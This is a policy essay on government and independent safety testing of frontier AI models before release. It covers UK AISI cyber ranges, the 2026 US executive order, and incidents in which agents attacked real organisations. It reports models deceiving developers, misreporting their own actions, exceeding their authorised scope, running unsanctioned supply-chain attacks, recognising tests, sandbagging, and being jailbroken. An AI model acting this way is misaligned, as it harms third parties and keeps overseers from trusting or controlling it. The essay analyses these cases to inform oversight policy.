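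The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believed Anthropic's decision broke its commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that the old pledge had always contained an escape clause, that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and that it now publishes more about its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic later clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it always had that freedom, and a pledge is useful because it applies even when the company would prefer not to pause.

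Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it expected pressure from rivals, before any model had forced the choice. This is still good evidence for the rivalry argument, since the company that had made the best-known promise concluded that no lab could sustain such a promise alone. Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic does.

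Voluntary testing cannot ensure that safety checks continue, because a lab under enough competitive pressure can stop doing them. That would require a rule that also binds the lab's competitors, and an American law would not bind a Chinese competitor.

### What governments know about weapons and attacks

The fourth argument is that judging some risks requires classified information, which would be true even for a lab with perfect motives and no competitors. Suppose a model suggests an unusual way to stabilise a nerve agent. A chemist at the company can say whether the idea is plausible, but a government scientist with access to classified records may know that a foreign weapons programme failed because of this problem and that the suggestion would have solved it. The company cannot see those records, and officials cannot publish the answer as part of a test without helping the people they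 want to stop.

The same is true of attacks on computer networks, where intelligence agencies know which methods hostile states are using. Anthropic has made a related point about protecting its models from theft, citing RAND, an American research organisation. RAND found that a security standard strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. This finding was about security rather than testing, but a lab that needs government help to defend itself against such attackers will probably also struggle to judge how useful its model would be to them.

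Voluntary access answers the argument from classified knowledge better than it answers the others. A lab that wants to know whether its model is dangerous benefits from asking people who know more, and CAISI's newer agreements already allow classified work. The argument is also narrower than the others, because secret knowledge of weapons does not help anyone decide whether a model deceives its users. Hatheway has a similar objection to putting intelligence agencies in charge of reviews, because she wants testers to look at data privacy and the integrity of information too. Officials who blocked a release on classified grounds might also be unable to tell the company what to fix.

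### Two models that labs held back

In 2026 two labs withheld models from release, although the first three arguments give reason to expect labs to release models they should have withheld.

In the spring Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that would use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, without selling the model to the public.

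None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerned hacking, so the company did more than it had promised. It still earned some revenue, charging participants $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The restriction was also brief. In June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this was less than three months after Anthropic had considered all existing safeguards insufficient. It may have spent those months building better ones, but nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether they were good enough.

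The second case was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved in late September after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and, without asking, carried on with tasks beyond what the user had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had scored worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original story did not identify them.

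OpenAI gave up a flagship launch on the eve of its annual developer conference because its own tests had found a problem, though no law required it to. This is evidence against the view that company testing is a sham. But the decision came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so the company had unusually strong reasons to avoid another embarrassment.

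OpenAI handled the earlier GPT-6 Astra differently. In August the company could not rule out that this model had "critical" hacking capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it extended its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach the critical level, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company would release it with limits. So OpenAI released, with restrictions, a model whose worst harms would fall mainly on strangers, and held back a model whose faults would have annoyed its own customers first. This is what we would expect from the argument about unequal harm. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and OpenAI may simply have had good safeguards against hacking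 and no remedy yet for deception.

Hatheway wrote of the Mythos decision that the public was relying on "the discretion of a small number of executives". That seems right even if they have all chosen well so far, and the purpose of a rule is to guard against a company that chooses badly.

### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

People who favour compulsory testing often point out that nobody may sell a new medicine or fly passengers in a new type of airliner on the manufacturer's word alone. The seller must first produce evidence of safety, and others set the standard and decide whether the evidence meets it. The same rules could apply to AI models. Companies would then no longer be the only judges of their own products, and a careful company would be protected from being undercut because its rivals would have to meet the same standard.

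Drug testing in the United States is only partly external, because the manufacturer usually pays for and runs the clinical trials, while the Food and Drug Administration sets the rules and reviews the results. The equivalent for AI would be a company that ran tests to an official design and submitted all of its data. That would be cheaper than a large government laboratory and would give the company fewer ways to choose convenient tests, but it would not give the company access to classified knowledge.

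Testing AI differs from testing drugs because a general-purpose model has no fixed use. A drug company asks for permission to sell a particular dose for a particular disease, and a trial can measure whether patients get better and how many have side effects. The same AI model can write wedding speeches and search for flaws in banking software, and its worst effects would probably come from a few users who are trying to cause harm. Observing a thousand ordinary users would reveal little about those effects.

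Models also keep changing after release, unlike approved drugs. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Developers also adjust the safeguards around a model after release, which can quickly make the same model safer or more dangerous. Anthropic's laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A regulator that copied the timetable of drug approval would approve outdated models, a separate problem from the long-running dispute over how much delays harm patients.

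Aircraft approval, on which Anthropic has modelled a proposal of its own, handles change better. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a design, and the manufacturer needs further approval for significant alterations but not for minor ones such as new seat covers. A similar rule for AI would require a new test when a developer made a model substantially more capable or weakened its safeguards, but not for small updates. Deciding which updates count as small would be hard, because AI developers have nothing like the century of accidents that taught aviation engineers which changes matter.

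A regulator can end up relying on the company it is supposed to check. The FAA lacked the staff to check everything on the Boeing 737 MAX itself, so it left much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate in the same way, since the labs employ most of the experts it would need.

### Whether liability could do the job instead

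The strongest argument against government testing accepts that firms' incentives are wrong but proposes to correct them through liability. If firms had to pay for all the harm they caused, the firm in the invented example would face an expected cost of $4 billion for a gain of $2 billion, so it would choose to wait. It would also spend the right amount on testing and safeguards without having to ask an official who knows less about the model. Harmless models would not have to wait for approval. Liability would also cover accidents during internal deployment, which a test shortly before public release would come too late to prevent.

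Insurance would help. An insurer that might have to pay out billions would want to examine the model first, and could charge more or refuse cover if the results were poor. This would provide outside testing without a government agency. Concern for reputation also pushes companies this way, and does so faster than any court, as OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra suggests.

For ordinary harms, such as a model that leaks customers' data, this reply is convincing. It fails when the damages exceed what the firm is worth. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay $200 billion. It can lose at most $50 billion, so at a 2 per cent risk its expected loss is $1 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it gains by releasing. In the example, full liability would deter only a firm with at least $100 billion to lose. OpenAI was already worth $300 billion in April 2025, according to City AM, so the largest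 labs' valuations might be high enough. But much of a lab's value would vanish after a disaster and would not be available to compensate the victims. Anthropic's policy also covers weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19, and no company could pay for damage on that scale.

Insurers face the same limit, and they have no past AI disasters to base premiums on. When insurers would not fully cover the worst nuclear accidents, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what reactor operators could owe. The operators still needed a licence.

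Liability also depends on proof. Suppose someone releases a pathogen after months of work with three chatbots, several textbooks and an open-weight model on a private computer. The victims would have to show which of these made the difference, and the conversations may no longer exist. If victims could prove their case only one time in four, a firm liable for all of the harm would expect to pay for a quarter of it, $1 billion in the example, and would release the model. A court could offset this by quadrupling the damages when it found a firm responsible, but it would then be asking for $800 billion from a company that could not pay $200 billion. Compulsory testing would make some of these cases easier to prove, because the victims' lawyers could ask for the results and find out what the developer knew at release.

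## How a government test before release works

Suppose an American lab has nearly finished a new model and plans to launch it in eight weeks. It has agreements with UK AISI and CAISI and wants both to test the model first. Outsiders know much more about the British process, because UK AISI has described its methods at length and publishes many of its results. Neither government can compel the lab to take part, so most steps depend on the lab's cooperation.

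### Choosing the model

UK AISI decides which models it would like to test. In October 2024, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it said it looked for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It acknowledged that its usual guide, the computing power used in training, could miss other risky systems, such as a small model trained mostly on virology data, which might need little computing power. It also saw reason to retest a model after release if the developer gave it new tools, such as web search, or let customers retrain it.

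The testers can choose only among models they know about, and they usually depend on developers to tell them about new ones. A lab that plans to use a model only internally has no launch date to announce and may never mention it. The testers also have limited staff. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the number of models UK AISI tested between 2023 and 2025 at 30.

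### The American procedure since June 2026

In the United States, the choice of models to test now follows Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, but the White House had not published the framework by September, so the text of the order is the best public guide. The lab in the example would go through the following procedure.

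1. While the model is still in development, the lab asks the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others. The decision rests on a classified benchmark of the model's hacking ability.
3. If the model is covered, the lab can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the lab plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
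4. The lab and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
5. The lab releases the model to the public when it chooses.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a lab could offer the government a single day and still comply with the order.

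The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. The Federal Register text gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consulting role, and does not name CAISI. These lead agencies suit an order about computer security, but the order leaves a large gap because it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen if that model was poor at hacking. CAISI's own agreements also cover biological and chemical risks.

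It is also unclear who runs the benchmark. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on the order, describes it as a process "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests companies could do the testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), expected the NSA to administer it. If a company ran the benchmark itself, it would again be judging its own product.

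To protect trade secrets, the order subjects the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It leaves the details to the framework. By its own terms, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a lab whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its agreement or on other laws.

The order does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming. Officials need only share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and developers have no duty to respond. The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An agency therefore cannot use the order to impose a compulsory licence, though Congress could still create one by statute. Ropes & Gray called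 the scheme "voluntary in form" but thought that it built significant institutions. A later law could use the same benchmark and officials in a compulsory scheme.

### How much of the model the testers see

Once the lab has agreed to a test, it decides how much access to the model to give. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors will miss too much if they can only question a model and read its answers. They wanted auditors to examine the model's internal workings, retrain it, and read documents about how the developer built it.

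A tester with black-box access has roughly the same access as a customer. That is enough to test whether the finished product gives harmful help and how easily someone can trick it into doing so. But when the model refuses to explain how to culture a virus, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered correctly.

UK AISI asks for a "helpful only" version of the model, which follows instructions without refusing, alongside the version that the public will get. It also asks to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to retrain the model. In a hypothetical test of 100 dangerous questions, if the helpful-only version answers 80 correctly and the public version answers 2, the underlying model is dangerous and the public's safety depends on safeguards that someone may break. If the helpful-only version also answers only 2, the safeguards hardly matter yet.

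A tester can learn more by reading the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. In one UK AISI test in 2026, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to carry out an attack and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A tester who saw only the request, the reply and the attack could have attributed the attack to a misunderstanding.

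Hurel and colleagues define white-box access, the most extensive kind, as full access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its architecture, its training data and the documents about its development. With the weights, a tester can retrain the model as someone who had stolen it would, or study its internal activity for signs that it detects that it is being tested. Grey-box access exposes only some of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word.

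Labs have a legitimate reason to be wary of outside testing, because model weights are among the most valuable things they own. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk in such testing, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after the test ends. They held workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, and concluded that developers restrict access because of security concerns, while evaluators go without information they need. The project was supported by Google and covers private evaluators, not government ones, but a government that holds weights from several labs would be an even more attractive target for spies.

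UK AISI limits the risk of leaking developers' confidential information by dividing its staff into groups that see only what their work requires, and by using code names for each company and each test. It also asks developers to promise not to log what happens during a test, since a log of the questions would reveal the government's methods and could help a company train its next model to pass.

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

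A tester who arrives a few weeks before launch sees little of internal deployment. Dario Amodei tried to address this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Unlike a visiting team, evaluators embedded in the company could follow a model through training, see what staff use it for before release, and notice when the company leaves out an awkward test. They could also compare what the company tells a government tester with what its own researchers say.

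Evaluators working inside a company would still be there at its invitation. Amodei and Altman have both promoted the work of independent evaluation firms, but their companies can limit the evaluators' access and skip their evaluations, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An evaluator who works among a company's staff for months may also come to share their view of what is normal. Bank supervisors and military inspectors have the same problem, and some rotate their people to reduce it. The pledges would be more useful if the companies guaranteed evaluators a fixed term, access to models in internal use, and the right to report to a government without the company's approval.

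Outside evaluation firms may also make the government's role less clear. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September includes third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked the Associated Press what part government testing would play if companies were hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that an intelligence agency can use classified knowledge in a test, which a firm hired by a lab does not have.

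### Running the tests

UK AISI does most of its preparation before the model arrives. Its staff start from a path to harm, such as an inexperienced criminal trying to make a chemical weapon, and work out which steps a model might make easier. They then write the tests, decide how to score them and draft the report, leaving gaps for the results. UK AISI compares this to preregistration, the practice in medical research of publishing a plan before collecting data. Preparing this way saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder for testers to change the standard after seeing the scores.

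In 2024 the institute described three tiers of testing, which it called a work in progress:

- Light tests are automated. A second AI model marks the answers against a scheme that experts have written. The whole process, including checks and a report, takes one to two weeks.
- Standard tests follow if the light ones suggest a worrying gain in ability. Staff spend one to two weeks looking for ways to get more out of the model and to defeat its safeguards.
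- Elevated tests bring in outside specialists and may include a trial that compares people using the model with people using only an internet search. They can take several weeks.

If a model needed all three tiers in turn, testing could easily take longer than the 30 days in the American order. The testers would have to start earlier, on an unfinished version, or stop before the most thorough tests. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on earlier versions that closely resemble the final one, but it wrote that researchers did not yet know how to define "sufficiently similar".

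Many of the institute's best-known results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its staff connect the model to software that lets it run commands and use the output to choose the next one. They set a goal, such as taking control of a company's research systems, and leave the model to work for hours. They record how many steps it completes as well as whether it reaches the goal, because a model that fails at step 30 of 32 is much closer to being dangerous than one that fails at step 3.

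Testers also have to review the steps a model took to reach its result. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a recent paper on evaluating agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking exists will miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

### What the testers have found

One of UK AISI's cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish. According to a summary by the security blog AppSec Adventures, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus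 4.6.

UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts for each version, chance could explain much of the gap between them on that range, but the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower". The institute concluded that a developer can change a model's abilities meaningfully without releasing a new model.

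By December 2026 UK AISI needed a harder range, so it built "Zero Energy" with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The earlier ranges had contained a route for the attacker to find, but UK AISI deliberately planted none in Zero Energy, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

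| Simulated network | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

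An equipment fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Almost any criminal who can get the model without its safeguards can afford an attack that costs $168.

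Real attackers would face obstacles that these models did not. UK AISI had switched off the safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network, which was small and had no real users. A mistake in the range's router also let the models start from a better position than the testers intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust, because the older model failed every time on the same range.

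In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations while supposedly completing security tests. UK AISI's report *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026) describes how the institute checked, before the model's release, whether Astra would do the same. The testers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people will install. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so none of Astra's actions reached a real target.

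Help Net Security reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When the testers rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, it still occasionally attacked outside targets. The classifiers meant to block such attacks were off, so these figures measure what the model attempts, not what a customer could make it do. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which UK AISI considered the main limitation of its results.

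OpenAI had reached a more reassuring conclusion, reporting in its GPT-6 Astra system card that the model was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be correct, because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack a third party, while UK AISI built its scenarios around situations in which earlier models had done so. A second tester is useful because it will think of different situations from the developer's.

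OpenAI disclosed some of the unfavourable evidence. The security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, pointed out that the system card also described simulated supply-chain attacks that independent evaluators had observed. But OpenAI left these attacks out of the launch announcement, and many more people read an announcement than a system card.

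Much less is public about the American results. CAISI says it has done more than 40 evaluations, but that total doesn't show what it found. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

### The report, the fix and the retest

The testers report their findings to the developer, if possible before the launch, and the developer decides what to do. The most useful findings are specific enough to act on, such as a list of the prompts that got past the developer's filters, rather than a general warning that the model is "risky". Classified findings are harder to pass on, and in 2024 UK AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about a problem that involved national security.

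Developers have acted on such reports in documented cases. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. An attacker could have combined them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws while attacking the released version, so customers had already been exposed to them.

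The same month, Anthropic described a broader change to its safeguards. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking that one method. Both companies have an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, and would be less keen to publicise a warning they had ignored.

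The effects of the Astra report are harder to trace. UK AISI suggested that sandboxing (confining a model to a sealed-off computer environment) and monitoring might be necessary in addition to OpenAI's usual safeguards. OpenAI was by then deploying monitoring for misbehaviour broadly, but its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which gave it enough reason to do this without UK AISI's advice.

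After a fix, someone should test the model again, and which tests they need to repeat depends on the fix. If the lab has added a filter, testers can attack the filter without repeating the capability tests. If it has retrained the model, older results may no longer hold, as the two versions of Mythos Preview suggest. However, nobody in Britain or the United States can require a retest, and a lab due to launch in three days has an obvious reason to check the fix itself and go ahead with the release.

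Attackers also keep trying after a retest. In February 2026 UK AISI presented an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems then available. In July it described attacking the monitors that AI companies use to watch models they run internally, which is a modest step towards testing internal deployment.

### What the public learns

UK AISI decides what it publishes, within the limits of its agreements with the labs. It usually issues a short post with the main numbers, and sometimes a technical report, but it does not want to reveal its full methods. If it published every question, developers could train their models on the answers, and some questions would help criminals. Outsiders must therefore take part of each result on trust. They may also have to wait for results. The Astra report, for example, appeared only after OpenAI had released the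 model.

The American centre has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress asked why in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though its job was the same. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

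When a test report is secret, customers, other governments and legislators can't learn from it or tell whether the lab ignored a warning. The lab itself can learn as much from a secret report as from a published one. Secrecy does the most harm under a voluntary system, because public embarrassment is then nearly the only penalty for ignoring a warning.

### When a test reaches the outside world

To find out how dangerous a model is, testers remove its protections and tell it to attack a target. These tests went wrong several times in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its own security evaluations. According to Help Net Security, a test environment provided by another company had been connected to the open internet by mistake. The targets should have been simulated, but some were real.

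UK AISI also had an incident that month, which it described in *Incident Report* (2026). It was comparing two cyber ranges and had done 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human volunteer on the project rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close to it.

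The agents did not escape, because UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. The instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack but, as OpenAI noted in its account, not what they could use the internet for. Some instructions also contained an error that made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

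The 10 runs are a poor basis for estimating how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, which left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. A test with different instructions might also have produced none of this behaviour or much more.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had placed no restrictions on the agents' network access, and called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The institute largely agreed. It had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Seven months earlier, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful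 or spontaneous behaviour.

Several precautions follow from these failures, and UK AISI has promised most of them. None should depend on the model's compliance. Testers should keep a model off the internet unless they can justify the connection, and then allow it to reach only the sites it needs. A person or program should monitor each run live and be able to stop it. In July, the institute's general security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the network and staff shut everything down within an hour, but the agents had already been active for about three days. The instructions should state what is forbidden as well as what is allowed, and staff should check that the task can be solved.

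Containment makes a test less realistic. A model that cannot download tools may score lower than it would in a criminal's hands, and one that meets only simulated people may realise that they are simulated. UK AISI accepted this loss of realism in its later work, testing Astra's conduct entirely in simulation and running Zero Energy with the internet off. The faulty router in Zero Energy shows why that was sensible. Testers will keep making such mistakes, but because there was no outside connection, this one spoiled part of a measurement and harmed nobody.

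A law that made government testing compulsory would put more unprotected models on government computers. It would have to set security standards for the testers and their contractors as well as the labs, and decide who pays if a test damages a third party's systems. Labs could fairly object to sharing their models because of these dangers, but keeping the tests in-house would not remove them, since OpenAI and Anthropic also lost control of models in their own evaluations.

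## What a test can show and what it misses

Testing an unprotected model carries risks, so the results need to be worth having. If testers watch a model take over a simulated company network, they know it can do so. They learn much less if it fails, because the model may lack the skill or they may have given it poor tools, too little time or too few attempts.

### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a fail

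In an example with invented rates, 100 of 2,000 new models (5 per cent) have a dangerous capability. A test catches 70 of those 100 (70 per cent) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 1,900 (5 per cent).

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 70 | 95 | about 42% |
| Pass | 30 | 1,805 | about 1.6% |

Before the test, each model had a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. A fail multiplies the odds of danger by 14, because dangerous models fail 14 times as often as harmless ones. A pass divides the odds by only about 3. If a poorer test catches only 30 per cent of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 5 to 3.7 per cent, while a fail still raises it to 24 per cent.

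Failing the test does not prove that a model is dangerous either. Dangerous models are rare in this example, so officials who blocked every flagged model would stop 95 harmless ones to catch 70 dangerous ones. They would do better to re-examine the flagged models with a slower method. How often a test raises a false alarm also depends on what it measures. A model that carries out a complete attack in a realistic simulation has shown the capability itself, whereas a model that scores well on written questions about viruses may be of little use to a criminal.

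The error rates of real AI safety tests are largely unknown. Doctors can check a new cancer test against biopsies, but AI testers have no large stock of models with known dangers to check their tests against. A regulator can count the models that fail, but it will learn about the dangerous ones that passed only if something goes wrong.

### What a few runs can rule out

Models do not respond the same way every time, so testers repeat each task. If a model does something harmful with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, seeing no harm in n runs is compatible with any p up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is about 26 per cent for 10 runs and about 3 per cent for 100.

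Ten clean runs therefore offer little reassurance about a model that could help an attacker. If the model's success rate were at the 26 per cent limit, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Rare misbehaviour is even harder to rule out, and it can still happen often in a widely used product. A product that handles 10 million conversations a day and misbehaves in one of every 10,000 would do so 1,000 times a day. Testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that a model misbehaves less often than that. Those runs would cost about $5 million at $168 each, the cost of a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's hardest network.

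The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often are not. A badly worded instruction that confuses the model in one run may confuse it in all ten.

### Abilities that the testers do not draw out

Testers have to get a model to show its full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. A model that fails at a task may succeed with better tools or more attempts. Criminals can keep trying for months after release, while a government tester in the United States has at most 30 days.

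OpenAI's own tests show how much the conditions matter. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the July attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal hacking test, mainly to agents that had used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort". The agents had also found a way to share work across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and OpenAI thinks this may have let them do far more than any one of them could have done alone. A tester who ran the same model once, by itself and on a small compute budget, could easily have concluded that it posed little threat.

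Testers can reduce this error with more time, more computing power and permission to retrain the model. But they can't know when they have reached the model's limit, so when a model passes, careful testers report that it did not succeed under the stated conditions.

### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can often tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a paper with two authors from UK AISI, measured this ability in 12 models. The models judged whether 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use; 413 were from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The models scored from 76 to 89 per cent, and the newest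 model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones.

Those scores measure what models can do when asked. They do not show whether a model considers, unprompted, that it may be in a test, or whether it then behaves differently. There is some evidence that test awareness can change behaviour. In a project with OpenAI published in September 2025, Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The model behaved worse when the researchers removed its thoughts about being in a test and better when they inserted such thoughts, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

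Other researchers have found less to worry about. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were in a test. It also cites a finding that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. How much recognising a test changes behaviour therefore probably differs between models, and a tester would have to measure it for each new one.

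Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters more when testers measure how a model chooses to behave than when they measure what it can do. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour can mislead testers simply by behaving well. To mislead them about whether it can write working attack software, it has to underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it has worked out that a simulation has no consequences.

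*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A law that recognises only passes and fails would not provide for this outcome. If an inconclusive test counted as a pass, a developer would benefit from having a model that was hard to test.

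Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have white-box access and any tools the developer uses to suppress test awareness. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such access, but its argument is sound, because nobody could have run the experiments on o3 or Mythos Preview with only a customer's access. Reading a model's written reasoning can also miss test awareness. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unspoken signs of it at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness the model put into words.

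### Results that depend on the scoring

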